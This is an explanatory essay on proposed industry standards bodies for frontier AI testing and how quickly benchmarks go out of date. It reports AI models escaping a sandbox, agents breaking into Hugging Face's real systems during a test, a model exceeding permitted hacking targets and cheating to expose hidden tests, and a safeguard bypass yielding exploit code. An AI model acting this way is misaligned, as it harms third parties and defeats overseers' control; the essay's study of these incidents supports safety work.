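# Whether industry-run standards bodies can enforce and revise safety tests for frontier AI

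## The industry bodies proposed for testing frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable current artificial-intelligence models. In 2026 a few companies build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek close behind. The models can write software, answer expert questions in biology and operate computers for hours, and these abilities could also help someone break into a power company or make a pathogen. Developers therefore test models before releasing them, and the US federal government mostly lets them decide how. The lawyer Jonathan Tam, in *United States*, describes the administration's approach as largely voluntary and industry-led. Several bills in Congress would make outside testing or auditing compulsory, but none has become law.

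In 2026 the largest developers proposed that an organisation they fund should write the tests for all frontier AI developers. American stockbroking has worked roughly this way for decades. Whether this can work for AI depends on what the organisation can make its members do and whether it can change its tests as the models change.

### Standards, the bodies that write them, and what an AI test examines

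A standard is a written technical requirement or test procedure used to judge a product, firm or practice. Examples include the specified dimensions of a screw thread and a procedure for holding a flame to a mattress and timing how long it takes to catch fire. A standards body writes, adopts and maintains standards, but it may have no power to make manufacturers follow them.

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body of regulated firms that writes and enforces rules for them, usually under a government agency called the supervisor. A code authority is a looser body, a committee or office that an industry sets up to administer a written code of conduct for its members. The distinction matters because companies can describe a planned body as an SRO even when its rules depend entirely on the members' continued consent.

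A frontier AI evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves when nobody is directing it, and how well its safeguards hold. The most familiar tests are for dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model can give real help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Unsafe behaviour is harder to test for. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was told to post a result on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, while running in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no route to the wider internet. The model spent an hour finding holes in the sandbox, then got out through them and posted the result. Testers also look for ways round a model's refusals, to see how well its safeguards hold. In June 2026, TechCentral reported, researchers at Amazon got past one of the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic, they asked the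 model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it identified the vulnerabilities and in one case generated code to exploit them.

Brundage et al. (2026) found that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading AI developers' claims about safety and security are accurate.

The Fable 5 affair also gave the companies their own reason to want a fixed procedure, such as a published test they could pass in advance. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, responded by putting Fable 5 and a sister model under export controls days after their launch. Anthropic had to switch both off worldwide, and restored them two weeks later after a negotiation that it said had no rules, protocol or playbook.

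### FINRA, the body that most of the plans copy

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and brokerage firms and is funded by those firms. It writes rules that bind them, and it can fine a firm or label it "restricted" to warn investors away. Its board includes industry members and independent "public governors", who have no material business tie to a regulated firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets, oversees FINRA and has the final say over its rules. Kahn describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations (SROs) and oversee them. That looks too strong, since the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees a comparable private body for the reliability of the electricity grid.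 But the SEC's authority over SROs helps to explain why it appears in plans for AI, even though it has no particular expertise in the subject.

### Google's FARO

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced Google's proposal on 25 June in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026). The white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (Google, 2026), asks federal policymakers to consider a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Industry would fund it well enough for it to pay market salaries and hire people who understand the models. Its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives, in a ratio that Google leaves open. A federal agency would oversee it. Google names Commerce, Treasury and Energy as candidates and is flexible about the choice.

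Google wants FARO eventually to keep a repository of testing standards and benchmarks, working with federal experts and drawing where possible on existing sources. These include the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded and that xAI has not joined. For the first few years, until common standards exist, each developer would write and publish its own safety framework, hire an auditor once a year to check that it had followed the framework, and attest to FARO that it had done so before any materially new release.

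Under Google's proposal, the auditor would work from a predefined set of documents, such as the summaries that developers publish with each model. The company could respond to the findings and submit a plan for correcting them before the auditor finalised the report, which would go to FARO in confidence. Each of these conditions favours the audited company, though Google defends the secrecy partly on security grounds, and a detailed list of a laboratory's weaknesses would indeed be useful to anyone who stole it. In the announcement, Walker calls the audits voluntary. Google leaves audits against common tests to "the longer term", when companies "could be required" to undergo them. Google speaks of empowering FARO to enforce its measures but does not expressly give it the power to stop a launch.

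Any company that had developed a frontier model would have to be a member, so the term needs a definition. Google proposes temporarily defining it as a model whose training took 10^26 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). It takes this number from other regulations, but argues that any such threshold includes some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, would "promptly" replace the threshold with a criterion based on capabilities, specifically whether a model can meaningfully assist cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

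Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects to the scope of the whole scheme. It argues that by reserving a special regulator for frontier AI and leaving chatbots and other everyday products to existing law, Google is helping to decide which harms count as AI problems. The objection is fair, but it bears more on what the body would leave out than on whether the body could do its job.

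### The standards body of Demis Hassabis

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own plan on X. He stopped running Google's AI work in August and now chairs DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). His plan resembles FARO in its funding and in drawing on FINRA, but it is more definite on several points where Google's paper is vague.

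The body would itself test frontier models for dangerous capabilities in cyber and biology, and for deception and other risks that arise when a model acts on its own. Government agencies and laboratories would help where national security was involved. The body would also write the benchmarks used to decide which models count as frontier. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community, TechCentral reported. Hassabis wanted most of the money to come from industry because the body would need world-class technical staff and enough computing power to test on a large scale, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

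Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release" in Hassabis's words. Kahn gives it as at least 30 days, which would guarantee the testers that time rather than cap it. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. This would apply to both open and closed models from any country, but start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

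The plan drew quick support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft called it important, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now directs the safety research group LawZero, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with volunteers but wanted a precise roadmap from the voluntary stage to the mandatory one, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Hassabis had said only that formalisation "could quickly follow". That leaves open who would decide whether the tests worked well enough to be formalised, and a company that expected to fail them would have an incentive to say they did not.

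Passing the tests would not have fully protected a company either. As TechCentral pointed out, the plan leaves the US government's export-control powers unchanged, so a determined administration could still pull a model that had passed every test.

### The Treasury's plan

The administration was meanwhile working on something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report on 20 July, described plans for an independent regulator that would vet the safety of AI models with input from industry. Kahn, relaying the same reporting, wrote that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, and the new body would answer to the SEC. All this came from unnamed sources, and the accounts leave unclear who would sit on the board and what power,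 if any, the body would have over releases.

Of the plans for an industry-backed body, this one was the clearest about who would supervise it, and for a few weeks it looked likely to happen. On 23 July, three policy researchers wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a FINRA-style body, and that its effectiveness would depend on design choices being made at the time.

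### Amodei's case for a statutory regulator

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took aviation rather than stockbroking as his model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued in June that frontier models should undergo compulsory testing and auditing, as aircraft do, under an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for risk in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks, but only in those four areas. Amodei would also add protections against political favouritism, a sensible concern given that Washington was targeting Anthropic that same month.

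His scheme has more room for private bodies than the comparison with aviation suggests. The tester could be a government agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, an approach he calls "regulatory markets". He would not let these organisations make the decision to block.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, goes further and sets out principles for a federal law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. They would also give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, an arrangement modelled on bank supervision. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more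 capable model to build its successors, except for safety work. Amodei proposes no values for the capability thresholds and would have a qualified agency set them.

The extension to training and internal use addresses a weakness in the other plans. The OpenAI model that broke out of its sandbox had not been released, and a test 30 days before launch comes too late to prevent that sort of accident.

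Amodei also says in the November essay that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public. Anthropic has taken some steps on its own, including delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, but he presents these as experiments, not permanent commitments.

### How the federal plan became SAFA

The three companies had all called for government involvement. Google had asked for a supervising agency, and Amodei for a regulator backed by statute. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* argued that the world needed more than voluntary commitments and individual company policies. But the body they began to build in September has no government supervisor.

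The White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but it stalled. 李, who wrote the fullest account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed the order. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported that Zuckerberg had also advised President Trump against the idea. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributed the failure to a lack of support inside the administration, which is compatible with both accounts. According to 李, the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it would go any further. The lack of a supervisor was therefore not only the companies' preference.

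The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been in talks before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for the industry to coordinate on testing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September and said the idea came from Hassabis. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the planned body would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and had a target date of the end of 2026 or early 2027.

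SAFA would mostly write standards. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for how developers report safety incidents, and certify the people who audit AI companies. It would also turn the voluntary promises laboratories have already made into specific standards of practice, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

The working group has not settled whether SAFA will test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does some of that testing now, and nobody has said how the two would divide the work. Some members of the group doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up. They have grounds for doubt, since Kahn reported in July that CAISI's director had resigned after about three months and that the centre was thought to have lost influence within the administration.

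Membership is also unsettled. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, though a sufficiently capable model could bring its developer in later. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessing, so its founders would have a say over which of their competitors fall under its rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that the laboratories could coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation.

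The working group's list of candidates for the body's senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan. Krishnan advised the White House on AI until June and had told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI". 金融界 reported that the companies had approached him about becoming chief executive. Paul Christiano, a candidate for scientific adviser, advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Any test of independence would have to deal with that tie to a founding company. 李 cautions that the group had not yet contacted everyone on its list.

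Most importantly, as Stan noted, nobody has set out any enforcement powers for SAFA. With no supervisor and no announced sanctions, it is, as planned, closer to a code authority than to an SRO like FINRA, which its founders often mention.

| Plan | Who writes the tests | Who pays | Who sits on the board | Who can block a release | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARO (Google, June) | FARO, with federal experts; each developer's own framework until then | Industry | Independent directors and industry representatives, ratio open | No express power | A federal agency, perhaps Commerce, Treasury or Energy |
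| Standards body (Hassabis, July) | The body, with government help on national security | Mostly industry | Majority of independent experts; also industry, government and open source | Nobody at first; later a model must pass before US deployment | US government, agency unnamed |
| Treasury-backed body (July) | The body, with industry input | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | The SEC |
| Statutory regulator (Amodei, June and November) | Government agency or licensed private testers | Left open | No industry board | The government | The government, under a statute |
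| SAFA (Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, September) | SAFA; whether it also runs them is undecided | Presumably its members | Undecided | No power announced | Nobody |

As of early December 2026, SAFA is probably still only a plan. One news aggregator reported a formal launch in October, but no known statement from the three companies or report from an established news organisation supports this. An October launch would have been at least two months ahead of the companies' target, and a few weeks earlier the chief executive, membership and testing role were still undecided. Almost all public information about SAFA comes from one report in The Information, which relied on unnamed sources. Stan says her outlet had not verified that report. OpenAI has confirmed the joint work but not the details.

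### The White House accord

Meanwhile, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The signatories were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, the parent of Musk's xAI. The chiefs of two of these companies had opposed the federal body.

Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on a timetable, CNA reported, citing a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce by then how it will put internal controls in place, including controls to keep models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies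 "will aim to" have an independent committee of the board meet by that date to review compliance.

These are dated commitments, which SAFA lacks. But each company commits to its own standards and its own auditor, and the commitments include no common test. States, including California, have begun to go further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes California's framework for independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that assess AI systems for safety.

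### Enforcement and revision

If SAFA or a similar body begins operating, it can enforce its tests only if a company that fails or declines one faces a consequence it would rather avoid. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, attributed the success of international bodies that set rules for banking and against money laundering to the consequences of ignoring those rules. In remarks quoted by TechCentral, he argued that when compliance is optional, the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard". Enforcement is harder when the company at fault helped found the body and pays part of its budget.

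An industry body also needs to be able to revise its tests. A test that separates safe models from dangerous ones this year may no longer do so in two years. Someone then has to reopen the text, agree on a better test and get it adopted, possibly over the objections of members who have spent money on meeting the old one.

Capture is control of a rule-maker by the firms it regulates, so that its rules serve them and not the public. It can spoil a test, and a captured body may even revise its tests often, each time in its members' favour. Non-revision is when a standard stays in force unchanged after the technology or the evidence behind it has moved on. This can happen even to a committee of honest and independent experts when no one has the duty, or the votes, to reopen the text, though people tend to blame capture for it too. Google's stopgap of 10^26 operations could easily go unrevised,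 even though Google already thinks it a poor measure, because other regulations already use it and "promptly" sets no deadline.

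## How quickly tests for frontier AI go out of date

A test for frontier AI can stop working in four ways. Models may answer nearly every question correctly, so their scores no longer differ much. The questions may leak into training data. Some questions may turn out to be wrong. And a new danger may appear that the test doesn't measure.

The best measurements of how quickly tests go out of date come from mathematics and programming benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored problems. Most of these are not safety tests, but they matter for safety because developers use them to judge how capable a model has become. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on when a model needs stronger safeguards, relies partly on tracking coding ability.

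### Models reach the ceiling

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original problems, written by mathematicians for the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest tier, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro then reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*), which works out at 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private.

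Epoch announced a harder test the same month. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes 68 conjectures that nobody had settled as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra scored 3%, although it scored near the top of another mathematics test in the same few weeks.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran out of hard tasks even faster. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a set of software tasks, then fits a curve relating that time to a model's chance of success. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) already described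 the enlarged set as nearly saturated. On 8 May, 99 days after releasing the new set, METR added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The next major update came on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In the six months before that, METR's chart could not give a reliable figure for the strongest models.

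When a safety test is meant to answer a yes-or-no question, it is less of a problem if models reach the maximum score. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and Astra's score of 100% shows that it can. But the test can no longer show whether Astra's successor is more dangerous than Astra.

### Questions leak into training data

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each is based on a bug that was reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. Because the projects are public, a developer that trains on public code can easily train on the answers too.

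OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether models had already seen the test's problems. GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns on each problem, trying to draw out details that would show they had. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so in one case when given only the problem's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026, 18 months after publishing it, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels it "Flawed".

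Tests of dangerous abilities also become less reliable when models have seen the test material before. OpenAI worried that its models had already seen the older vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, so it built a second version from vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%, and the score of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, so the drops may not be due to leakage alone. But the new version also separates the models more, with Astra succeeding about seven times as often as Sol, compared with about 1.3 times as often on the old version.

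Keeping test questions private helps, but a developer that funds the test may still see them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. When Epoch checked whether this access helped, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, so there is no sign of an advantage. A standards body funded by AI developers would need to run the same check on its own tests, and would need some questions that no member had seen.

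### Questions prove faulty

OpenAI also found that many SWE-bench Verified problems were unfair. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, could not reliably solve in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail missing from the problem description, such as the name of a function, and rejected correct repairs that lacked it.

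The 59.4% rate applies only to the 138 hard problems that OpenAI audited, which makes 82 unfair problems, or about 16% of the full set of 500. A model that had not seen the answers was therefore unlikely to score above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Progress had seemed to be slowing partly because few fair problems were left to solve.

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test of the same kind. Models' scores on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a second audit, estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. SWE-Bench Pro leaked less than the test it replaced, but it may well have had more broken tasks.

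FrontierMath needed similar repairs even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted it. In May 2026 Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final figure, after the June correction, as 42%. In Tier 4 alone, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. Some of the rise from 5% to 97.6% may therefore come from better questions rather than better models.

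Broken questions in a test are hard to spot while models are weak, because failing a broken question looks the same as failing a hard one. They become visible once models can answer most of the sound questions. A standards body should expect to find a test's faults late, quite possibly after it has used the test to pass or fail a developer.

### A danger the tests never covered

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.) OpenAI responded by building a test that it says was informed by the incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards,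 and Astra never did.

OpenAI published these results quickly, within two months of the breach, but there had been earlier signs. When METR (2026) evaluated Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic software. In one case, Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. At that point, the behaviour was mainly a complication in estimating Sol's time horizon. OpenAI built a test around something similar only after a real break-in.

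The new test also covers only a small part of the problem. In November the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a set of long tasks in 11 fields. Models broke at least one rule of the task in 196 of its 200 cybersecurity trials, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Those trials involved several models and counted any broken rule, so they do not contradict Astra's score of 0% on OpenAI's test. They do suggest that such a score is weak evidence that a model will follow instructions elsewhere.

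Meanwhile, an existing check had become weaker. Developers look for bad intentions partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's.

### How many tests fit into five years

Some standards bodies require a review of each standard every five years. The table shows how many times each of three tests would have gone out of date in that period.

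| Test | Start | Point at which it stopped working | Lifetime | Lifetimes in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026, through leakage and faulty questions | 18 months | 3.3 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | September 2026, at the ceiling | 14 months | 4.3 |
| METR's enlarged task set | January 2026 | May 2026, for horizons above 16 hours | 99 days | 18 |

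These three well-documented failures are not a representative sample of all tests, and METR's tasks still work for weaker models. But on a five-year cycle, even SWE-bench Verified, which lasted the longest of the three, would have stayed in force for three and a half years after its owner abandoned it.

SemiAnalysis plans to update GDPx every three to six months, or 10 to 20 times in five years. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. For some purposes, they would drop fixed dates. Each finding would instead carry conditions and lapse automatically when a key assumption fails, and a major release or serious incident would trigger a new review. The three researchers who wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations would write a duty of regular revision into any standards body's charter. They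 would also have the body certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one model on one day goes out of date quickly.

All of this takes money and skilled labour. Greg Burnham argues, in an article listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math*, that a new reasoning test must now give up at least one of four conveniences: using only text, being short, being easy to grade, and having human experts who do better than the models. METR's experience supports his argument, since it had timed humans on only five of the 31 long tasks in its January set and had to estimate the times for the rest.

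AI can do some of this work. OpenAI used agents to help find the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and says such checks were impractical at scale until recently. But when METR had models invent new evaluations for its November update, its staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. For now, a standards body that wants a new test every few months needs experts to write it.

### Why the pass mark has to change as well

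Changing the tasks in a safety test changes what its pass mark means. Suppose that a standards body had required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above three hours. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on METR's original tasks and 214 minutes on the enlarged set, so the same model would have gone from below the limit to above it. The horizon for one version of the older GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Three hours also falls within GPT-5's uncertainty range on both sets, so neither result would have been a safe basis for deciding whether to require the safeguards.

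Replacing a test also interrupts the record of progress. METR retested only 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks, partly because some of the others were no longer available. Time horizons since 2023 had doubled about every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones, so progress looked faster after the switch. METR thinks the new set is better and worth the change, which seems right, but a regulator comparing this year's models with last year's would need to know which set each result came from.

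The obvious remedy is to run the old and new tests on the same models. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch did this on a small scale in January by rerunning one corrected problem on every model that had scored over 10%. A standards body could do the same only if its members kept their old models available for testing.

A change in how results are analyzed can move a model across a threshold even when the test questions stay the same. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a curve-fitting mistake had cut recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. Sol's result depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which the model had cheated. A standard would have to specify the method of analysis as well as the questions, and someone would have to revise that method when models found new ways to cheat.

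Success half the time is a low standard for judging whether a model is reliable, but a stricter one would need far better tests. METR (2026) estimated in January that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98% and would appear to have no 99% horizon. SWE-Bench Pro, in which 30% of the tasks are broken, has far too many faults for this kind of measurement.

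### How developers have revised their own rules

Developers can rewrite their own safety rules whenever they like, so these rules show what happens when revision is easy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to the capabilities of the company's models. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It strengthened reporting by building it around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, which give outsiders more to hold Anthropic to, but it dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

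There is a reasonable case for that change, because if one careful company stops while its rivals carry on, the main result may be that less careful companies take the lead. But a close competitor doesn't make a model less dangerous, and the old pledge was probably the most serious consequence in the policy. Anthropic delayed a training run later in the year, which shows that it may still slow down when it chooses to, but this is a much weaker assurance than a rule.

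One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns "dramatic acceleration" of AI research by AI. In September METR (2026) looked for such acceleration in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, using five chosen tasks, but did not set out to check Anthropic's compliance with any threshold in its policies. A deeper METR investigation in November estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. If she is right, Anthropic can either do what its policy then requires or rewrite the threshold, and it could describe either as keeping the policy up to date.

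OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework in two ways in April 2025. It removed persuasion from the list of dangers that it tracks, and it allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic adopted a similar provision about other developers ten months later.

OpenAI tightened its practice after the Hugging Face breach. It paused some training for two weeks and announced that it would revise its rules, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It placed Astra at the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity and released it in a form that refuses advanced hacking tasks. It also added monitoring that can stop a model's actions if they look unauthorised. OpenAI said in the launch announcement that less restrictive safeguards would follow within weeks, to let defenders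 do more with the model. This may well improve security, but it would loosen the restrictions soon after OpenAI imposed them.

Frequent revision is therefore not evidence of improvement. A revised rule is better if it would catch dangers that the old one missed. At both companies, the people who make that judgment work for the company that must follow the rule.

### The review clause in the European Union

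The European Union has put its detailed rules for AI developers in a voluntary Code of Practice, which is easier to change than a law. Its AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that lawmakers wrote the Act before agents came into wide use and assumed that a system's risks would stay fairly stable. The Code, published in July 2025, explains how developers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the Act. The paper finds that the Code goes much further than the Act on preventing misuse.

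Article 56 of the Act leaves the review of the Code to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Office is to "encourage and facilitate" the review and adaptation of codes of practice "as appropriate", particularly as formal European standards emerge. The article sets no interval between reviews and names no event, such as a serious incident, that would require one. Developers and outside researchers can ask for a review, but the article gives them no power to start one. It is unclear whether the Office has started one. By December 2026 the Code was 17 months old, about as old as SWE-bench Verified was when OpenAI abandoned it.

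## How regulated firms gain control of a standard

A few firms with a lot at stake usually organise better than a large public whose members each have a little at stake, as the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a weaker safety test saves each of five companies $20 million and costs each of 100 million people $2. The public loses twice as much as the companies gain, but nobody will hire a lawyer to save $2. Each company, however, can afford several full-time staff to argue for the weaker test. Members of the public also have a reason to leave the work to others, since they benefit from a stronger test whether or not they helped to get it.

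George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulators in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often want regulation, because a government can keep out new competitors and suppress rival products, as butter producers wanted to do with margarine. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States with many farm trucks tended to allow heavier loads, and so did states where railways carried freight over long distances and competed less with trucks.

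This can't be a complete explanation, since Congress has passed strict car-safety and clean-air laws over the objections of well-organised industries. It is also hard to apply to technical standards, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a committee adopted a manufacturer's wording under pressure or because the manufacturer's engineers understood the problem best. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss propose a demanding test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required and show that the rule moved away from it, towards what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry intended this and did something that plausibly caused it.

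Large AI firms also disagree with one another. The heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed the federal body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were prepared to work with. An AI standards body could therefore serve some firms at the expense of others, as happened in two industrial cases that reached the US Supreme Court in the 1980s.

### Votes

The most visible way to control a standard is to win the vote on it. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private membership organisation, revises the National Electrical Code every three years. By the 1980s, 26 American states had adopted the code word for word and another 19 with amendments. The code covers conduit, the tubing that carries electric wires through walls and floors, which was then mostly steel. In 1978 the manufacturer Carlon asked the NFPA to add its plastic conduit to the code. Without that addition, Carlon could not sell it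 in most of the country.

The NFPA panel responsible for conduit first rejected plastic conduit, then approved it in December 1979. NFPA members still had to approve the decision at their annual meeting in May 1980. Allied Tube & Conduit, which made steel conduit, arranged with other steel companies to sign up new members just before the meeting and outvote Carlon's supporters, according to the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*. Allied paid the membership dues and expenses of 155 people.

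Allied's own lawyer, Marvin Frankel, told the Supreme Court at the hearing in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) that anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote. He said Allied's recruits included executives, employees, sales agents and the wife of a sales director. Together, the steel companies had 230 votes, and the meeting rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. The Court added in its opinion that group leaders had used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote.

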